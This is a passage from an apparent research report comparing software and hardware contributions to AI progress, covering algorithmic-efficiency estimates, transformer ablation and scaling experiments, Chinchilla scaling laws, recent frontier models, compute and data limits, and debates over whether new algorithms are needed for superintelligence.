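Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central figure of 6. They combined 38 benchmarks, because a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once they all score near 100%. They assumed that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability passes difficulty. Fitting these curves to 1,324 scores put 179 models on one scale, where GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

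To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in how much compute went into them. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. After allowing for compute, the leading models still gained 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This k comes from only twelve models, four in each family. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone would give 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different and were suspicious of it, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

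The highest figures measure "catch-up" progress, which compares the compute used by the first model to reach some level of performance with the much smaller amount a later model needs to match it. In 2025, Aaron Scher put it at 16 to 60 times a year. Part of this fall comes from compute that the later model's total leaves out. Its developers may have trained it on answers from a much larger model, a technique called distillation, without counting the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Catch-up also compares a first model that used a lot of compute with whichever of many later models used the least. It suits Barnett's question of how long governments could restrain AI by limiting the size of training runs, but it probably overstates how fast the best training methods improve.

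Other work points to lower figures. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that the 2024 language-model estimate suffers from selection bias. Developers do not choose their compute at random. If the amount they use is related to how good their methods are, a fitted formula can give the wrong effect for compute, and the error is then counted as software progress. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this may cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. A total gain of 2,200 times over ten years would be about 2.2 times a year.

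*The Price of Progress*, another study led by Gundlach, measured the cost of running models instead of training them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it found that this cost fell by a factor of about 3 a year (3.2 on a test of graduate-level science questions). Raw prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Raw prices also reflect cheaper hardware, sellers' pricing decisions and the extra training compute that developers use to make models cheaper to run, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out.

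*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists two estimates of the gain from everything developers do to improve a model, including work after its initial training. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a gain of about 3.5 times a year in 2025, and Anson Ho estimated 10 times in 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
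| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for text prediction | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | Training compute for text prediction | about 2 | – |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference compute for a science test | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
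| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All improvements to a model | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, 2026 | All improvements to a model | 10 | – |
| Scher | Catch-up by later models | 16–60 | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring performance differently. Error in predicting text mainly reflects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Benchmark scores also reflect later training. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that this was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. A study of text prediction up to 2023 includes none of that improvement, while the 38 benchmarks are probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, where this kind of training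 may help most.

The estimates that extend beyond 2024 also rely on limited data, because leading companies rarely say how much compute they use. Cunningham and colleagues describe the available figures for recent models as uncertain. If outsiders overestimate a new model's compute, they will underestimate how efficient its software is.

Every figure in the table is higher than the 1.3 to 1.5 times a year that cheaper chips provide. Total training compute grows about fourfold a year, so software contributes less than compute if the estimates of 2 or 3 times a year are right, and more if those of 6 or more are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates a software share of 40% from the 2024 language-model estimate and 52% from the benchmark scale.

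The same paper also averages four estimates to get about 2.5 times a year. Three of them measure all progress in their area, but the fourth, about 1.09 times a year, covers only the part of the gain found by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale. Without it, the average would be about 3, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from averaging different quantities.

### Testing one improvement at a time

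Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in language models. They ran an ablation experiment on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), replacing one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They then measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach the same error.

| Modern choice | Older or alternative choice | Gain |
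|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, an older function | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

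The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team reverted four components of the transformer to their 2017 versions, multiplying the separate losses gave a 3.55-fold loss, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team suggested that an old component may perform worse among modern parts than it did in its original system. If so, adding up published improvements one by one will exaggerate progress.

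All the changes they tested therefore gave a gain of less than 10 on small models. Some other improvements are difficult to test at that size. Published estimates suggest about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying everything together gives

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

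To reach 22,000, there would have to be another factor of about 290.

### Gains that grow with scale

The team looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes on the same kind of web text. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and the largest transformer 29 million. They estimated that even a perfect model would have an error of about 1.9 on this text, because no one can predict every word. They then fitted the rest of the error to

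remaining error = A × compute^(−α)

A larger α means error falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM had an α of 0.067, compared with 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for a modern one. The two transformers have similar values, so the improvements since 2017 give nearly the same gain at every scale. The LSTM's α is lower, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed a 60-fold gain to the same change.

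To keep up with a 2017-style transformer, an LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.33, the ratio of the two exponents (0.089 / 0.067). Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore requires a 21-fold increase in the LSTM's, which roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

The other scale-dependent change in their account is a correction to how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues led developers to favour larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute as budgets grow beyond that.

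### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute behind a typical notable model in 2023. They measured all gains relative to an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| All changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 0.41 |
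| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 |

In logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes account for (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53, or 88%, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach's team suggested that better data, better text splitting, many small untested improvements or errors in their own extrapolation might explain the gap. They compared their rate of 2.1 times a year with the earlier study's 2.83, but this overstates the difference, because a total of 22,000 over the same eleven years would be about 2.5 times a year. Whitfill's correction would lower that total to about 2,200, slightly below the reconstructed figure. He questioned a statistical method while Gundlach's team ran new experiments, so their rough agreement makes the lower totals more believable.

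In the reconstruction, whether software has improved faster than hardware also depends on the size of the model. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the smaller experiments, the total gain from algorithms might be only 20-fold. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, so hardware has improved more at that size. At 2023 budgets, the gain from algorithms is about a hundred times larger than the gain from hardware.

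This bears on the argument that AI depends on rare inventions. If one change of architecture produced 72% of the logarithmic gain over a decade, progress was much less even than the smooth trends in the early estimates suggest. Anyone who extrapolates those trends is in effect assuming either that growing compute will keep increasing the benefits of the last big invention, or that another invention of similar importance will arrive in time.

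### How far the extrapolation reaches

The reconstruction is weakest in the gap in scale between its experiments and its conclusion. The largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on the common rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token. The 2023 compute budget is about 65,000 times larger.

Small errors in the exponents change the total a great deal over that distance. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fitted errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the older estimate of 22,000. A cruder version of the test, which also changed the errors at small scales, gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

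The LSTM's curve is probably the less reliable of the two, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The team tuned both kinds of network in the same way and found that one-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones, but they could not rule out that other settings would make LSTMs scale better. Similarly, people long believed that plain gradient descent was far worse than Adam (the method on which AdamW is based) for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

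Outside evidence on exponents is mixed. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol's 2021 study of speech also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Several other studies found that changing the architecture or training method made little difference to the exponent, and some theorists think it depends mainly on the data.

Larger experiments would help and need not be very expensive. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would take about three days to do 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 500 times the compute of the largest transformer run in the study. LSTMs would take longer because they process text one token at a time, which uses such chips poorly. Even so, a university lab could probably test whether the curves continue to separate over much of the missing range.

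The study did not test data, although better data counts as software under the definition used here. One large comparison of training sets claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own new set, while most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an article titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If they are right about recent models, changes in architecture may have mattered less since 2023 than in the decade before.

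The estimate of a 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, but nobody knows which rule many of them used.

There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew within the range the team tested. The figures of 3,360 and 88% are much less certain, because both assume that the advantage keeps growing at the same rate across nearly five more orders of magnitude.

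### Whether the shares can be separated

If some gains depend on scale, a developer who only increases the budget can seem to be improving the software, and the apparent rate of improvement depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect for a mixture-of-experts transformer trained with more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the second comparison shows no progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledged a related problem with their estimate of sixfold software progress a year. They assumed that progress is the same at every scale because they had too little data to check.

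Their figures can also show how this affects the split between software and compute. Compute grows 1.3 million times between a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose a developer makes this whole increase with an LSTM and then switches to modern methods. The switch multiplies effective compute by 3,360, for a combined gain of about 4.4 billion times. Software accounts for 3.53 / 9.64, or 37%, of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

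If the developer instead switches to modern methods first, while models are still small, the switch provides only a 20-fold gain, and software's share of the same combined gain falls to 1.30 / 9.64, or 13%. The two results differ by a factor of 168, which required both the new methods and the larger budget, so crediting it to either one is a matter of convention. The old solvers and computers in the previous section raised the same problem, but here the shared factor is much larger than the 20-fold gain from software alone.

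Gundlach and colleagues concluded that measured algorithmic progress may slow substantially if compute stops growing. One reply is that researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. When budgets grow fourfold a year, a method that helps only larger models is worth more than one that helps only small models, so researchers look for methods that help larger models and abandon ideas that stop working as models grow. If budgets had stayed flat, the same researchers would have looked for ways to improve small models and might have found more than a 20-fold improvement.

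Some evidence supports this reply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, all of it after the invention of the transformer, and much more than the small gains that Gundlach's team found from changes to the transformer since 2017. But training time also falls when faster chips or better code do the same number of FLOP more quickly, so the two results do not measure quite the same thing. Some of the methods that people later used to train GPT-2 cheaply may also have come from research with large budgets elsewhere.

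Researchers can measure software's contribution if they specify the old method, the new method and the amount of compute. To estimate software's share of progress over the whole history of neural networks, they would need to know what people would have invented if compute budgets had stayed flat, but the historical record covers only a period when budgets grew rapidly.

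## Scaling laws and the case that hardware drives progress

People who think hardware drives AI progress can accept that nobody can isolate software's share of past gains, because their case rests on two long-running patterns. Methods that use a lot of computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem, and neural networks' errors fall predictably as they are given more compute. If both patterns continue, researchers might reach superintelligence mainly by building larger machines and keeping whichever methods use them well.

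### Raw power

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) made an early version of this case. Moravec estimated that the human visual system performs about ten billion simple operations a second, each on one point of an image. A PDP-10, a common laboratory computer, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation on every point of a million-point picture, so it was 1.6 million times slower than the visual system. Moravec thought this gap explained much of the field's disappointing progress. Researchers were looking for methods that needed little computation, even without evidence that such methods existed.

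He compared AI to flight. Building an aeroplane with a weak engine is extremely difficult, but with enough power even "a shingle will fly", and engineers can then improve a bad aeroplane by experiment. He expected AI researchers with fast machines to start with crude methods that needed a lot of computation and refine them in the same way.

In his reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also suggested that if brute force was enough for vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly. On Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that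 much computer time. But McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy's test is fair for running a program, but not for finding one by training. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, needs about 1.4 billion FLOP to classify a picture. At a million operations a second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, that would take about 25 minutes, although the machine's memory was far too small to hold the network. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken the PDP-10 about 16,000 years. So McCarthy was nearly right that a 1976 computer could recognise objects with the right program, and Moravec was right that researchers needed much faster machines to find that program, at least by training.

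In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that the idea that hardware was sufficient but concepts were missing "can seem plausible for reasoning". He called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a more general conclusion from seventy years of AI research. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He gave four examples:

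- **Chess.** Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** Programs succeeded about twenty years later, by combining search with what they learned from playing against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a 1970s competition, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.
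- **Vision.** Researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or cylinders. Neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced them.

Sutton argued that researchers plan each project as if their computing power were fixed, so adding human knowledge seems like one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. A general method can use the extra power, while hand-written knowledge often makes a program too complicated to benefit.

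This argument is about which software succeeds. Search and learning are both software, and somebody had to invent the versions that worked. Similarly, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview on Cheeky Pint that progress is fundamentally about compute, but that "you need an algorithm that is scalable" to use it. On this view, the most important inventions are those that let people use more hardware.

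Sutton's examples relied more on human knowledge than he suggests. Deep Blue evaluated positions using thousands of features that IBM's team chose and tuned with help from grandmasters. The vision networks he praised use convolution, a design with the built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton also chose his examples after the winners were known. Evolving programs by trial and error can also use any amount of compute, but as Lanier noted, it produced only isolated successes. A researcher who accepted the Bitter Lesson in 1990 would still have had to guess which compute-intensive method to try.

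### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law makes the hardware argument more precise. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With plenty of data, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the error by about 5%. Ten times more compute, divided in the best way between model size and data, cut it by about 11%. The network's shape mattered much less, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. These results are some of the best evidence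 that hardware drives progress, because they meant that developers could improve a model by enlarging it, without first working out what it lacked. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but pointed out that it had to flatten before the error reached zero.

A DeepMind team allowed for that limit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

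error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.
- A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited model. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error from having limited data. B and β work in the same way.

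The last two terms together are the reducible error. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. As the budget grows, the best division makes both terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible error ∝ compute^(−αβ/(α + β))

The published exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give a power of −0.155. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70).

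Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published values were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of points in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. The published margins of uncertainty were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

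| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Cut in reducible error from 10 times more compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible error | 88 times more | 49 times more |

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit, using only the runs below 10²¹ FLOP. Its exponents imply that ten times more compute cuts the reducible error by 37%, and that halving the error takes only 33 times more compute. The fits roughly agree about the next tenfold increase in compute, but their long-range forecasts diverge quickly.

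### A better model from the same compute

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times more compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that when compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should each grow by about 3.2 times. They attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the parameters at each step. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, however much text the model read, and this made shorter runs look worse than they had to be. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann's team trained.

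To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more data, using the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

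Chinchilla is a clear case of better software at fixed compute. Applying the formula to both models suggests that the new division helped as much as two to four times more compute would have. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the team also improved the rule for adjusting parameters, changed how it split text into tokens, and made only two runs at this scale. Chinchilla also took about a quarter as much compute to run. Many developers have since trained small models on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because they expect to spend a lot of compute on running them.

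### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

OpenAI increased training compute roughly a hundredfold with each new generation of GPT models until GPT-5. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 2020 is the best example of hardware driving progress, because the two models had nearly the same design. GPT-3 could do many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI published little about GPT-4's design, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its improvement came from hardware and how much from software.

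GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was another test of scale. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. Tmychow estimated how much better GPT-4.5 should have been from the trend across eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of one another and probably had similar software. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted. Yet it disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If he was right, Anthropic had found a way to make a better coding model with less compute.

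That cheaper way was probably through post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It includes the training for long reasoning that developers adopted in late 2024. This is a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly illustrates the tenfold saving in pretraining mentioned earlier with a developer who could replace $200 million of pretraining with $20 million, and still spend only $2 million on post-training.

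GPT-5 used these methods on a smaller model. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. Software explains this gain if one counts only the final training run. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Reinforcement learning also depends on earlier scaling, because it can only reinforce solutions that the model already finds some of the time.

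These models use more compute to answer each question, which is another way for hardware to contribute. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, while o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74%. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. That nine-point gain came from inference compute alone. The 62-point gain over GPT-4o came from both new training and longer answers, and the result does not separate their effects.

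### The record to 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. Scores rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The faster growth began while training runs for the best models were growing slowly. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

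On the scale from Ho and colleagues described in the previous section, GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4, and they estimate that each unit of the natural logarithm of compute adds 0.168 points. Tripling training compute would then add roughly 0.168 × ln 3 ≈ 0.18 points, or about a sixth of the gain. The rest must have come from better software, more experiments and longer reasoning, and the last two use extra hardware.

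Some estimates of a model's compute are based on its benchmark scores, so using them to test how well compute explains benchmark scores would be circular. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute this way.

Astra's predecessors needed less compute than the old trend implied, but Astra was a very large training run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Brockman as saying it was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips ran for three months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they did about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four times as much as GPT-4.5's pretraining. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited better pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as large investments. Both hardware and software changed, and no published experiment separates their effects.

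Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have risen fast. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025, and OpenAI claims 98% for Astra. The two figures come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI reported that Astra solved all but one of these on Epoch's test. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. The improvement is still much too large to dismiss as noise. But every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so the result may be weak evidence of progress on work without such answers.

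### From lower error to greater ability

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but superintelligence depends on what the model can do. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that prediction and ability could be very strongly connected. For example, text on the internet includes lists of large numbers followed by their prime factors, and a model could predict those factors reliably only if it could find them. Predicting all text perfectly would therefore take more intelligence than the people who wrote it had.

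But average error barely reflects such abilities. With the corrected values, the formula gives Chinchilla an error of 1.97, compared with a floor of 1.82. This means that Chinchilla typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, while a perfect predictor would give it about 16%. Everything a perfect predictor could do better than this 2022 model accounts for only those two percentage points. Nobody can tell from the formula which abilities will appear as error falls, or how much compute each will take. In OpenAI's 2020 tests of GPT-3, a version with 13 billion parameters solved about half of two-digit additions and subtractions, while the full model with 175 billion solved nearly all of them.

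Fogelson and colleagues offer a simple explanation for such jumps. If a model has to get T tokens right in a row and L is its reducible error, its chance of success is about e^(−L × T). For an answer of 1,000 tokens, an L of 0.001 gives a 37% chance, and an L of 0.0001 gives 90%. A smooth fall in error can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability. Reducing the error tenfold, as in this example, would take between 400,000 and 3 million times more compute, depending on which values in the table above one uses. If compute grew fourfold a year, that would take about a decade. The calculation assumes that one wrong token ruins an answer, but models that reason at length can often correct their own mistakes. Scaling laws for pretraining do not include this improvement.

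Whether progress seems to slow also depends on how people measure it. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One gives it short tasks and wants fewer mistakes, so the benefit of larger models shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants it to complete longer tasks with acceptable reliability. Task length has no upper limit, so larger models may keep getting more useful to that engineer.

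### How far compute can grow

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost about $500 million. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run a thousand times larger would be possible in five years. Allowing for cheaper hardware, it would cost roughly $65 billion to $135 billion, and the scaling laws above predict that it would cut the reducible error by about two thirds. A company might pay that for a model that could do most office work, but probably not for a slightly better chatbot.

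Power is another constraint. Training on 100,000 of the chips that OpenAI used for Astra takes roughly 200 megawatts. A run a thousand times larger and of the same length would need 200 gigawatts, about 40% of average US electricity use, unless chips become more efficient. If efficiency improved as fast as hardware prices fell, the run would still need about 25 to 55 gigawatts.

Text may run out sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with ten trillion parameters should be trained on about 216 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 26 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take a little over two years at the recent growth rate. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may get around this limit by learning from data they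 generate themselves, in simulations or through actions in the real world. Developers would then use compute to replace scarce text.

That replacement works best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning also needs suitable tasks, which take time to design and collect. More chips let a model attempt more of those tasks, but somebody still has to define success. Nobody has a quick and reliable way to score a business strategy or a new scientific theory.

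Some prominent researchers expect these problems to stop the current approach before it reaches human-level AI. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling language models will not be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a return to "the age of research again, just with big computers". Sutton has also criticised language models, despite their success with large amounts of compute. However, Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

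### Routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues consider what might happen after AI reaches human level. They set a higher bar for superintelligence than this report does, since they require a system to outperform large organisations of people. They describe four routes, which could operate together:

- **Scaling** would make human-level systems larger or let them think for longer. It is the route closest to the hardware argument.
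- **A new paradigm** would replace today's methods with better ones. It depends on new ideas, which is what the software-bottleneck claim says about superintelligence in general.
- **Collectives** would combine many AI systems. They need enough hardware to run the systems, and software that lets them work together well.
- **Recursive improvement** would use AI to improve AI. It could draw on both hardware and software.

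If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will be ten billion times larger in a decade. Genewein and colleagues attribute the algorithmic part of this growth mostly to many small improvements. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it came instead from a few large changes whose benefits grew with scale. If so, the trend depends more on larger budgets than Genewein and colleagues suggest.

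Cheaper computing would have large effects even if the best systems stopped improving. If the cost of a fixed task keeps falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Many people could then afford what only the richest companies can do now. But making a billion-dollar mathematical proof cheap does not change the proof, so cheaper computing does not by itself produce superintelligence.

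Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how new abilities will depend on effective compute, which is the relation that matters most here. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute, ten years of tenfold annual growth would provide only ten such steps. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same growth would make AI systems billions of times more capable.

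## Which abilities may need new algorithms

Some abilities may improve so slowly with more effective compute that scaling is not a practical way to get them. People who defend the software-bottleneck claim today usually name one such ability and argue that language models will not acquire it through scaling. This argument is easier to test than the older complaint that nobody knows how to program a mind. The best-known versions come from LeCun, Sutskever, Sutton, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Each names a different ability, though several could be missing at once.

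### Predicting what actions will do

LeCun thinks language models lack a good model of how the world works. They predict tokens, and most video generators similarly predict pixels, including details that nobody could predict and that rarely matter, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works roughly like this:

1. A network turns what the system sees into a summary, which is a list of numbers.
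2. A second network predicts the summary of a hidden or later part of the scene.
3. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the real one, so the summaries can leave out unpredictable detail.
4. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

Training also has to rule out a useless solution in which every scene gets the same summary, since that would be perfectly predictable.

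Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of the idea. Transformer reports that a robot using it moved unfamiliar objects on command. According to Meta, the model learned from more than a million hours of video but only 62 hours of robot recordings, and succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts to pick up and place such objects. Planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to longer plans and to tasks outside the physical world.

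LeCun supports his view by comparing the data that reaches a four-year-old's eyes with the text used to train a language model:

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

model: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10¹³ bytes

The rate of 2 megabytes a second is plausible, since Moravec's figure for the retina gives about 2.5 for two eyes. So the child has taken in about twice as many bytes as the model, which suggests that video could supply plenty of data if text runs out. The comparison also weakens the common claim that children learn from very little data, at least if data is measured in bytes.

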